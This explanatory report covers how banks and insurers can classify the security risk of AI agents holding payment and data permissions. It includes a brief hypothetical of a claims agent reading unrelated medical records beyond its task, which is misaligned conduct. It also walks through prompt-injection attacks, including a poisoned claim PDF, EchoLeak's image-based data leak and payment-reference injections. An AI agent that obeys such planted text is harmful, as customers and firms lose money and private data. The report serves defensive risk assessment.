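# Classifying the security risk of AI agents that act with delegated authority in banking and insurance

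## Agents that act for banks and insurers, and how they are attacked

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and calls tools that read data or change something outside the model. Unlike a chatbot that can only explain a bank's refund policy, an agent with a refund tool can pay the refund. Banks and insurers have started to give agents work that staff used to do, such as answering customers, drafting credit assessments and checking small claims. This work requires permission to open customer records, write in the firm's systems and, in some cases, move money.

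Classifying the security risk of an agent that acts for a bank or insurer means deciding by rule, usually before it goes live, how much harm its permissions could do if somebody turned them against the firm or its customers. This is harder for agents built on language models than for ordinary software, because the models follow instructions in plain language and cannot reliably tell the firm's instructions from a stranger's. Anyone who can get text to an agent therefore has some chance of using its permissions. Some methods classify an agent by the combination of inputs and permissions it has. Others classify it by how bad its mistakes could be and how much it does without a person, or score it on several dimensions.

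### Delegated authority, held by people and by software

Delegated authority is permission to act in the name of a firm, an employee or a customer, within stated limits. Finance has long relied on it. A company's payment mandate with its bank specifies which employees may release payments, up to what amount, and whether two of them must sign. An underwriting limit sets the largest risk an underwriter may accept without asking a senior colleague. Claims handlers have settlement limits and must refer larger claims to someone more senior. These limits cap the loss from any one bad decision, and each decision is attributed to a named person.

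Firms have always delegated to people whose minds they could not inspect, but Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that this relies on arrangements that software lacks, even when it has the same limits. A firm can question and sanction an employee who approves a payment, but when an agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the firm has named someone. Sign-offs and audits run at the pace of human work, and an agent produces more than they can handle. People say when they are unsure, while a model writes about as fluently whether or not it has grounds for what it writes. Outsiders can steer an agent through anything it reads, whereas steering an employee takes the kind of deception that firms already train their staff to spot.

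Dykstra reasons from how organisations work, offers no measurements, and grants that insider threat is an old problem. Still, the point about steering is hard to dismiss when assessing security. A settlement limit of 2,000 euros per file suits a handler who makes occasional mistakes. But if an attacker finds a sentence that works on an agent, the same sentence may work on the next fifty files, and the losses could reach 100,000 euros.

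Most public information about the authority that banks and insurers have already given AI agents comes from the institutions' own publicity. *AI In the Next Phase*, a 2025 page from the US custody bank BNY, reports over 100 "digital employees" with their own credentials and supervisors. Some of these digital employees work in payment teams. In Axios's *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), BNY's chief executive explains that each has a login and an email address so that it can work in the bank's systems as a person would. By April 2026 there were about 140, according to PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). BNY does not say whether any of them can release a payment on its own.

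In Singapore, DBS (2026) announced on 28 July that its assistant for corporate customers had become "fully agentic" for 350,000 users. It acts only on instructions from logged-in customers, and the examples in the announcement are look-ups, such as checking whether a payment went through. The bank's assistant for individuals is due to start blocking and replacing cards in the fourth quarter. About 1,500 DBS staff are also getting agents that carry out more than 70 tasks in corporate credit assessment, after a pilot with 150 staff, as finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reported in August 2026.

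In July 2025, the insurer Allianz began using seven cooperating agents in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. The agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, then propose an amount. Allianz promised in *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (November 2025) that a person makes every payout decision. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026) says that potential rejections go to experienced handlers but does not repeat the promise about payouts, though this may only be a difference in emphasis. The same page reports that Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Allianz does not call that system an agent, but the system takes in customers' invoices and leads to payments without a person reviewing each claim.

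The agents these firms describe mostly read, draft and recommend, and a person often takes the last step. Their security risk is harder to classify when no person takes that step.

### Prompt injection

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it produces its next output. In prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions into that text. In the direct form, the attacker enters the instructions personally. For example, a customer types into the bank's chat window that the refund rules changed this morning and that the agent should pay at once. If the customer has logged in, the bank at least knows who is typing.

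In indirect prompt injection the attacker never talks to the agent. He plants instructions in material that it will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Against an insurer's claims agent, an attack could run like this:

1. The attacker files a small claim and attaches a repair invoice as a PDF. White text on the white page states that the claim has passed review and that 1,950 euros should go to a certain account.
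2. The agent opens the file with a document tool, which extracts all the text, visible or not.
3. The software around the model places the extracted text in the prompt, after the insurer's instructions and the policy data.
4. The model works out the next step from everything in the prompt. If the planted sentence prevails, the next step is a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number.
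5. The payment system checks the agent's credentials and its limit, finds both in order, and pays.

The attacker has stolen no password and broken into no server. The log shows a payment by an authorised agent within its limit.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025, that prompt injection's resemblance to an attack engineers already know misleads them. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, a careless program pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database cannot execute the text, whatever it contains.

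Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection, because the firm's instructions, the employee's request and the claimant's PDF all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can mark the PDF as data, or train the model to give the firm's instructions priority. David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He says there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection was fixed. He is more certain that, in present systems, some of the risk remains whatever product a firm buys.

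In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper in which Google's engineers also concede that current model architectures do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. Willison, a software developer who writes often on the subject, objects that the paper elsewhere asks whether an agent can "clearly distinguish" trusted from untrusted input, which implies that a firm could answer yes. The paper also explains why agents are more vulnerable to planted text than chatbots are. An agent repeatedly plans, acts and reads the result, and each cycle is another opportunity for attack. If the agent stores planted text in its memory as a fact, the attack can resurface weeks later in an unrelated task.

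### The confused deputy

Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a bank's archive service can open every customer's statements, and a clerk who is allowed to see only her own clients' statements asks it for another customer's file by name. If the service checks its own permissions instead of hers, it gives her the file. To prevent this, the service must check the permissions of whoever makes the request.

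That cure largely fails when the deputy is an agent. A call to the payment tool carries the agent's credentials, but the text that led to the call may have come from the insurer, the claimant or both. There is no reliable record of which text caused the model to make the call, so the tool can check only the agent's own rights. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He advises judging the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

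He also repeats a rule of thumb, from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Applied strictly, this rule would stop an insurer's agent from settling a claim after reading the claimant's PDF, because claimants may file claims but not settle them.

### A library of risks from European banks and insurers

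*Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), published by the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), lists six risks, including prompt injection, and illustrates each with one example from banking and one from insurance. Security specialists from EFR's member institutions drew up the list in workshops between late 2025 and early 2026.

| Risk | Illustration from banking | Illustration from insurance |
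|---|---|---|
| Use of tools beyond their purpose, or escalation of privileges | Somebody manipulates a customer-service agent with a refund tool into sending a large transfer to an outside account | A claims agent searches medical records that have nothing to do with the claim, to "improve reasoning" |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hidden text in an invoice instructs the agent to delete audit logs | A competitor hides prompts on a public website, and a market-analysis agent reports false conclusions |
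| Weak third-party components | A flaw in an open-source memory library opens other customers' sessions | Attackers compromise an outside identity-checking agent and file fraudulent claims under invented identities |
| Loss of oversight and drift in autonomy | A wealth agent buys volatile assets against the client's stated appetite for risk | A pricing agent finds correlations that stand in for protected characteristics |
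| Feedback through memory | A credit or fraud agent measures new cases against its own past rejections | An underwriting agent reuses old reasoning and becomes less sensitive to new evidence |
| Market instability | Similar trading agents at several banks sell together after a small shock | Reinsurance agents rely on a faulty model and withdraw cover across the industry |

These scenarios are hypothetical, and the June 2026 paper is a proposal on which EFR is still seeking its members' comments. EFR says the likelihood and impact of such risks are hard to assess at this stage. Several of the scenarios need no attacker. The claims agent, for example, uses access it already has to read unrelated medical files, without anyone tricking it into doing so. A firm that adopts a test built around prompt injection will learn little from it about the trading agents or the pricing agent, and will need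 another way to assess them.

When there is an attacker, the damage depends on what the firm has allowed the agent to do. An attacker can use the invoice to get audit logs deleted only if the agent processing it holds an entitlement (a permission recorded in the firm's access system) to delete logs, and it is hard to see a business reason for granting one. The refund agent is harder to restrict because it needs permission to pay people. EFR would put a fixed check on the amount and beneficiary in front of the refund tool. The illustration does not say whether the manipulation arrived in the chat window or in a document, but this does not affect the size of the loss.

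### Three properties

A firm can check what an agent is connected to, even though it cannot know in advance whether an injection will succeed. Three properties matter most.

**Sensitive access** means that the agent can read private data or reach systems that matter, such as customer accounts or medical records.

**Untrusted input** is text or data reaching the model that someone outside the firm's control could have written. Where it is stored doesn't change this, so a supplier's invoice is still untrusted after an employee saves it to an internal drive.

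**Outbound action** means that the agent can change a record, move money or send information to someone else. The category covers both money and information because a payment can also carry information. For example, the reference line of a euro transfer holds up to 140 characters, enough for a name and a diagnosis.

The attack on the claims agent came in through the PDF and used the payment tool to take money. The same agent could also leak the medical records within its reach. The payment is a rogue action and the leak would be a disclosure of sensitive data, the two harms that the Google paper puts first, according to Willison. A combination test, such as Meta's Rule of Two, classifies an agent by which of the three properties it has at the same time.

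### Inherent risk, residual risk and the use of a class

Risk managers in finance assess each activity's inherent risk, before counting any controls, and its residual risk, after counting each control at the strength it has shown in tests. For an agent, David C's worst-case rule, which assumes that the attacker has the agent's tools, gives a usable measure of inherent impact. Under this rule, the attacker could have the claims agent pay him up to 2,000 euros per claim until someone noticed. A filter that catches most poisoned PDFs lowers the residual risk but not the inherent risk. It is a partial mitigation, a control that makes an attack rarer or less harmful without removing any of the three properties.

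Insurers may apply the two terms differently and so record different inherent risks for identical software. One may treat the 2,000-euro limit as part of the agent's design, while another treats it as a control on an agent that could otherwise pay any amount.

Responsibility for these judgements follows the industry's "three lines of defence" model. The first line is the business unit that runs the agent, here the claims department, which owns the risk. The second line is the risk function, with compliance, which sets the classification rules and challenges the department's answers. The department has an interest in a low class because it means fewer approvals and an earlier launch. The third line is internal audit, which independently checks whether the other two have done what they claim and reports to the board.

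An agent's risk class determines who must approve it, which controls it needs and how often it must be reviewed. Firms need to classify agents because they cannot examine every one in depth. DBS staff created 10,000 personal agents within months of getting the tool in late 2025, the bank's chief executive told The Business Times in a May 2026 interview. Her own agent collects banking news, whereas the bank's credit agents draft the memo a manager uses to decide whether to lend. Few people would give both the same scrutiny. EFR advises firms to classify use cases by autonomy and criticality, and to match the required approvals to what is at stake.

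Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, likewise recommend light checks across the whole inventory and more thorough assurance for the riskier part. They assess each deployment, meaning one agent as it runs in one firm, with its model version, tools, credentials, data and controls. The same product poses a different risk with live credentials than in a test environment with read-only ones, so a vendor's certificate cannot determine its risk class. A US bank also cannot simply extend the tiers it uses for its statistical models because, as Hsu and colleagues note, the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) leaves generative and agentic AI outside model risk management.

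### Four illustrative agents

The four agents below are hypothetical, and no firm runs them in exactly this form. Each is simplified so that a classification method must produce a definite result.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | Documents that claimants email; policy and medical records | Pay claims up to 2,000 euros | Sensitive access, untrusted input, outbound action |
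| Onboarding agent | Applicants' documents and personal data | Record a decision to accept or reject; it has no channel to the outside | Sensitive access, untrusted input |
| Payment-run agent | Internal files only | Send transfers | Sensitive access, outbound action |
| Public-enquiries agent | Emails from strangers; no customer records | Reply by email | Untrusted input, outbound action |

The claims agent pays claims with no person involved, which goes further than the food-spoilage agents that Allianz described in 2025. The payment-run agent does work that accounts departments have automated for decades, but a language model now plans the steps. An attacker who takes control of the public-enquiries agent gets no customer data but can write to the public from the bank's address.

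The onboarding agent's classification is debatable. The table gives it two of the three properties because it can write only a decision and no information leaves the firm. But recording a decision changes a record, which counts as an outbound action on a literal reading, and that would give the agent all three properties, like the claims agent. The distinction makes no difference to a fraudster with a forged passport, who wants the agent to record "accept" so that the bank opens an account.

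## Classifying agents by the combination of what they can reach, read and do

Supporters of the combination test assume that an agent will at some point obey a planted instruction, and they classify the agent by what the attacker could then do. That depends on the data sources and tools the bank has connected to the agent, which the bank can look up before launch. They avoid estimating how likely the agent is to obey, because that likelihood changes whenever attackers find new wording.

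### The case for classifying by design

Published defences often fail once attackers adapt to them. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Developers had reported that almost no attacks got through most of these defences, but the researchers' adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

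The combination test therefore starts from David C's worst case, in which the attacker has the agent's tools. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which covers agents that run computer infrastructure, states this assumption directly ("we grant the attacker the agent"). It ties each property to something an engineer can inspect. Untrusted input depends on which tools the agent may call, sensitive access depends on its access rights and stored passwords, and outbound communication depends on the rules for outgoing network traffic. The paper reports no measurements, but its argument depends little on them because it concerns what the settings permit.

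The strongest recent evidence against the premise is an outside firm's test that Anthropic published in August 2026. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code, its programming tool. Willison would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack through a malicious software package that he doubts any version of the safeguard could stop. The test covered 72 prepared scenarios for a programming tool, so an insurer can't infer much from it about injections in claimants' PDFs.

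### From browser code to agents

The rule for agents that Meta published in 2025 takes its name and form from a rule for writing browser code. *The Rule Of 2* allows developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe implementation language, and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a mistake in handling a malformed file can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory and take control of the program. A browser needs all three somewhere, but code that combines them tends to produce bugs of High or Critical severity.

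Chromium's security team will generally refuse a new feature that has all three. Its developers can then do one of four things:

- rewrite the code in a memory-safe language;
- run it in a sandbox, a process stripped of most of its privileges;
- accept input only from a source whose identity they can prove cryptographically;
- convert the input into a format too simple to hide an attack.

The rule has a price. Chromium admits that it has kept developers from shipping features, and some older code still breaks it.

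Agent builders can't rewrite the language model to make it safe, because every current model mixes instructions with data. If the model counted as the unsafe language in Chromium's rule, an agent could have untrusted input or high privilege but not both, and few useful agents would pass. The rules for agents drop the language condition and split privilege into reading and acting. An agent that handles untrusted text may then have one of those privileges, but not both.

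*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) proposed such a list in June, apparently without Chromium's in mind. In a note that August, *Chromium Docs* (Willison, 2025), Willison credits the developer Alex Russell with pointing out the resemblance. His three elements are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could steal the data. He proposed the list partly for people who assemble agents from other companies' tools, because a vendor who secures one tool can't know what a user will combine it with.

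Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, cites both predecessors and widens two of Willison's elements.

| Rule | Input | Access | Third element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, 2019 | Untrustworthy input | High privilege | Unsafe implementation language |
| Willison, June 2025 | Untrusted content | Private data | Communicating externally |
| Meta, October 2025 | Untrustworthy inputs | Sensitive systems or private data | Changing state or communicating externally |

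"Changing state" means altering anything outside the model, such as a balance, a record or a setting. The addition matters in finance because a thief who can redirect money doesn't need to steal data. Suppose a refunds agent reads customers' messages and account histories, and can credit refunds only to the customer's own account with a fixed reference line. It passes Willison's test because it can't send data to an outsider and so has only two of his three elements. But a customer could still get a refund she isn't owed by planting an instruction in a message. The agent fails Meta's version of the test because crediting an account changes state.

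Willison welcomed the change because he thought the one problem with his trifecta was that it covered only data theft. Both versions remain in use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, keeps external communication as the third element, while *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) includes modifying databases and writing to an agent's persistent memory in that element. A bank whose policy forbids "the trifecta" needs to state which version it means, or its departments will reach different decisions about the refunds agent.

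### What Meta's rule requires

Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta's rule is that agents must have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- **[A]** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

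If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, the agent must not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta doesn't define "reliable", and how well human approval works is a separate question. Meta also warns that the rule supplements ordinary security principles and does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

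The word "can" makes this a rule about capability. A payment tool that an agent uses twice a year counts as much as one it uses every minute, because an attacker would choose when to use the tool.

The classification applies to a session, which lasts as long as the model keeps the same context window, the text it works from. Closing a mailbox doesn't remove an email that the agent has already read. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) therefore proposes an access system with "sticky" properties, meaning that a session keeps every property it has acquired, even after the agent gives up the permission that brought it. Only the part of the system that issues credentials can open a session, so an agent can't clear its record by asking for a new one.

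Sticky properties are stricter than Meta's rule in one respect. Meta says it can be safe for an agent to browse the internet, then permanently lose its means of communication before opening internal systems. Parkinson and colleagues' system would block that last step, because the closed channel still counts. Meta's position seems right about data theft, since data can't leave through a channel that closed before the agent read it. But the sequence is safe only if the agent also can't change anything important in the internal systems. An agent that reads customer data first and gets a channel later, with a stranger's text already in its context, breaks both versions of the rule.

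### A conjunction, not a sum

Write U for untrusted input, S for sensitive access and O for outbound action. Each tool or data source carries a set of these marks, which may be empty. An agent fails if the marks on everything it can use in one session, taken together, include all three:

**fail = U and S and O**

The combination test gives different results from adding up points. If a bank scored each property from 0 to 5, an agent that reads many documents from strangers and millions of medical files, but can't send or change anything, might score 5 + 5 + 0 = 10. An agent with moderate amounts of each property would score 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and look slightly safer. Under the combination test, the 10-point agent passes because an attacker who controls it has no way to get anything out, while the 9-point agent fails because it has all three properties.

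For the same reason, the test doesn't measure how much harm an agent could do. An agent that can pay out 20 euros fails just as one that can pay out 2 million does, so a bank can't use the test to decide which of its failing agents to fix first.

Parkinson and colleagues keep the hard limit but add a graded measure below it. In their system, extra authority uses up part of an agent's budget, and the amount used is multiplied by 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three properties that the session already has. The multiplier is 1 with none of the properties, 1.5 with one and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request. They have not yet tested the scheme, but it would let a bank record that an agent is close to the limit without treating it as a breach.

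### The marking procedure

A bank could run the test in four steps.

1. List every tool and data source the agent can use, including those it gets through a shared login, and every screen or message that displays its output.
2. Mark each item with every one of the three properties that it brings to the agent. A single field that an outsider could have written is enough for the untrusted-input mark, and an item can have more than one mark.
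3. Check whether one session can combine all three marks.
4. If it can, remove one of the properties or require approval, then mark the changed design again.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts data-retrieval tools by who controls the data they return, which is useful for step 2. In an email program, the tools that fetch the user's contacts and drafts are trusted, while those that fetch received emails and attachments are untrusted, even though all of them read from the same account.

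The insurer's claims agent might be marked like this:

| Item | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outbound action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants' emails and attachments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy records, coded fields only | No | Yes | No |
| Medical records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment tool | No | Yes | Yes |

Medical records count as untrusted because outside doctors wrote them, even if few doctors would attack an insurer. The payment tool has two marks because it reaches a sensitive system and moves money. Removing the mailbox would therefore not fix the agent, because the medical records would still be untrusted input. Removing the medical records wouldn't fix it either, since the payment system would still count as sensitive access. Any agent that combines outsiders' text with a payment tool fails, even if it can't open customer files.

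Meta illustrates step 4 with a hypothetical email assistant. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta counts an assistant with either limit on sending as lacking property [C], although it can still send email. A stricter bank might say that these limits narrow the property without removing it.

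Which property to give up depends on the agent's task. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, recommends counting the properties before a run starts and notes that the task often requires one of them, so a different one has to be removed. An insurer, for example, has to read what claimants submit to settle claims. Using a form with coded fields instead of free text would leave much less room for an injected instruction, much as Chromium's developers convert files to simpler formats. Willison generally finds it easiest to cut off the ways out for data, but an agent that pays claims couldn't do its job without them.

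### Hard markings in finance

A customer record may contain text the customer wrote, such as a complaint or an explanation of income, even though the bank owns the database. Noma Security demonstrated the risk of such text in 2025 with ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agent platform that Willison describes. An outsider put instructions in a public contact form, and the software stored them in a sales record. When an employee asked the agent about that record, the agent followed the instructions and leaked customer contacts. A record with free text therefore needs two marks, untrusted input and sensitive access. If the bank gives the agent only balances, dates and product codes, the record needs only the mark for sensitive access.

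**Payment references.** Anyone who knows an account number can add text to its owner's transaction history by sending a cent. The security firm Blue41 sent two cents to a customer of a European bank, with instructions in the description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it displayed a fake request to log in again inside the bank's app. The bank's guardrails missed the text because it looked too much like ordinary transaction data. Blue41 sells monitoring for such systems, and outsiders can't check the details because it doesn't name the bank.

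A second case partly supports it. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how its researchers could have hijacked a customer's session at their own business bank through text that the bank's chatbot read and displayed. They got the text to the chatbot through an uploaded invoice and through payment references. The invoice demonstration is clearer because, in the video of the payment route, the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the chat. The bank fixed the flaw two days after they reported it in July 2026.

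If transaction lists contain untrusted text, almost any assistant that can tell customers what they spent last month has both untrusted input and sensitive access, even without tools. Its class then depends only on whether it can take outbound actions. A bank could avoid this by leaving out the reference field, but customers often need that field to recognise a payment.

A web lookup tool can send data out as well as read it, because the address it requests can contain data. If the address includes a customer's account number, whoever runs the site receives the number. An unrestricted lookup is therefore both untrusted input and outbound action, so an agent that combines it with access to customer data fails.

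Meta's hypothetical travel assistant may visit only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has composed itself. Anthropic had a similar restriction on Claude's web tool. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had got around it because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher extracted a user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic stopped the tool from following those links. Before leaving the outbound column blank because of an address rule, a reviewer should check who can add addresses to the permitted set.

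A lookup in an official company register is easier to classify. If it accepts only a registration number and always contacts the same register, an attacker has no obvious way to receive what the agent sends. The results still count as untrusted input, because companies choose their own names and describe their own business.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a security flaw in the deployed assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a case in which a short list of tools would have hidden one of the properties. Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material, follow the instructions and leak confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything.

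The outsider's email was the untrusted input, and the employee's mail and files gave Copilot sensitive access. Outbound action is harder to see because Copilot couldn't send emails on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). But it could put an image in its answer, and the employee's program automatically fetched the image from an address that contained the stolen data. The attack got past Microsoft's filters for injected instructions and links, as well as its limits on where images could come from. A reviewer who listed only Copilot's tools would have found nothing that sends data and might have approved the agent, which is why step 1 of the marking procedure includes the screens that display an agent's output.

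Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Willison's description fits better because EchoLeak was also a demonstration.

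Reddy and Gujral mention two kinds of repair by Microsoft, which now strips certain links and images from outside content and reportedly offers options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts. Excluding all outside messages would stop the attack at the start, but the assistant could then no longer summarise customers' messages. Blocking the routes by which data can leave prevents the leak, although planted text can still distort an answer. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests, but OpenAI acknowledges that it does not keep injected text out of the material ChatGPT processes.

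An agent can still send data out after one route is closed if others remain open. In May 2026, Willison reported that another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, could leak files through images in messages that the agent sent to the user's own inbox. A bank that has fixed one leak should therefore keep the agent's outbound mark until it has checked every other route.

### Verdicts on the four agents

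The claims agent fails, and the other three agents pass. Each pass depends on a marking that the bank would have to defend.

| Agent | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | Fails | Nothing in doubt: it reads claimants' documents and can pay money |
| Onboarding agent | Passes | Recording "accept" or "reject" does not count as outbound action |
| Payment-run agent | Passes | No outsider wrote any text in the internal files, including invoice lines copied from suppliers |
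| Public-enquiries agent | Passes | It sees only the email it is answering and cannot search older correspondence that contains customers' details |

The onboarding agent is the least clear pass, because the decision it records would count as a change of state under Meta's wording. To pass it, a bank has to define a change of state more narrowly, for example as one that moves money or sends information outside the bank. Even an agent that clearly passes can still do harm with only two of the properties, an objection Willison raised in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*. Connecting an agent to other agents or giving it memory can also add the third property.

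The insurer could remove the claims agent's payment tool and have the agent propose an amount for a handler to pay. Allianz described this arrangement for its food-spoilage claims in 2025. Meta's rule would also let the insurer keep the tool if a person had to approve each payment. Lowering the limit from 2,000 euros to 200 would reduce the loss from each bad payment, but the agent would still fail Meta's rule.

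## Classifying agents by consequence and autonomy

Meta's rule treats an agent that can pay out 200 euros the same as one that can pay out 2 million. That difference matters to financial supervisors, who classify an agent by the harm it could do to customers and the firm, and by how much it does before a person steps in.

### The case for starting with consequences

An insurer's agent can pay the wrong person because a claimant planted an instruction, because the model confused two columns in a table, or because a vendor changed the model overnight. The combination test covers only the first of these causes, although a customer who wrongly loses a claim is harmed as much by a misread invoice as by an attack.

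Consequences are often easier to estimate than the chance of a fault. For an agent that makes payments, a rough ceiling on the loss is:

**maximum loss = L × r × t**

Here L is the most that one payment can cost, r is the number of payments per hour, and t is the number of hours before someone notices and stops the agent. Suppose the claims agent settles 30 claims an hour and a fault goes unnoticed for four hours. The insurer could lose 240,000 euros with a limit of 2,000 euros per claim, or 24,000 euros with a limit of 200.

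Autonomy raises both r and t, because the agent works faster than staff and nobody checks each payment. The calculation covers only money, so harms such as a leaked diagnosis or a wrongly refused loan need a separate judgement.

US supervisors took this view before banks had many agents. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, compared AI with electronic trading. He said both technologies first supply inputs to human decisions, then assist human actions as a "co-pilot", and finally execute their own decisions as agents. The risks of weak controls "increase steeply" across these phases, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). He wanted banks to establish controls and clear accountability before moving to each new phase. The same model could pass through all three phases unchanged.

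### The gap in the model-risk guidance

Banks validate and monitor the statistical models that score borrowers or estimate losses, a practice called model risk management. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on it with a new text, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. With it, the OCC (2026) withdrew its main 2011 bulletin on the subject, along with a booklet for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

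The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A regression that scores loan applicants therefore falls under the guidance, while an agent that reads the applicants' documents and drafts the credit memo does not. The piece criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to answer many of the questions about agents on their own.

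Banks still had to manage the risk despite the exclusion. The agencies recognised that a bank's existing risk management and governance should inform its controls on these technologies, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). But the agencies gave no method for deciding which agents needed the most attention.

The three agencies also planned to request information on model risk management and banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that formal guidance would follow. In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued a framework for state examiners. The OCC followed on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

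### What the OCC issued, and for whom

The OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term covers even a simple chatbot that gives a branch's opening hours. In discussions of AI, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. The OCC's term follows an executive order published in the Federal Register in October 2026.

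The framework is for the OCC's examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It applies to the examination of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, but not to insurers, which the OCC does not supervise.

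The OCC wants banks to manage AI's contribution to each risk where they already manage that risk. For example, an agent sending money to the wrong account is an operational risk, while an agent misstating a loan's interest rate is a compliance risk. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and a bank need not define a separate appetite for AI risk. The OCC expects to revise the document regularly, and discloses that it prepared the text with AI's help and that a human reviewed and approved it.

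Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that most of the OCC framework describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations, so it may carry more weight in practice than this wording suggests. Their reading is plausible, though both law firms have a commercial interest in advising banks. A bank may use another classification but will probably have to explain it to an examiner who has the OCC's tiers in mind.

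The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars".

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is not fit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management |
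| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

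Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. Only the risk component assigns a class. Most of the other components describe work that a bank could do more or less thoroughly depending on that class.

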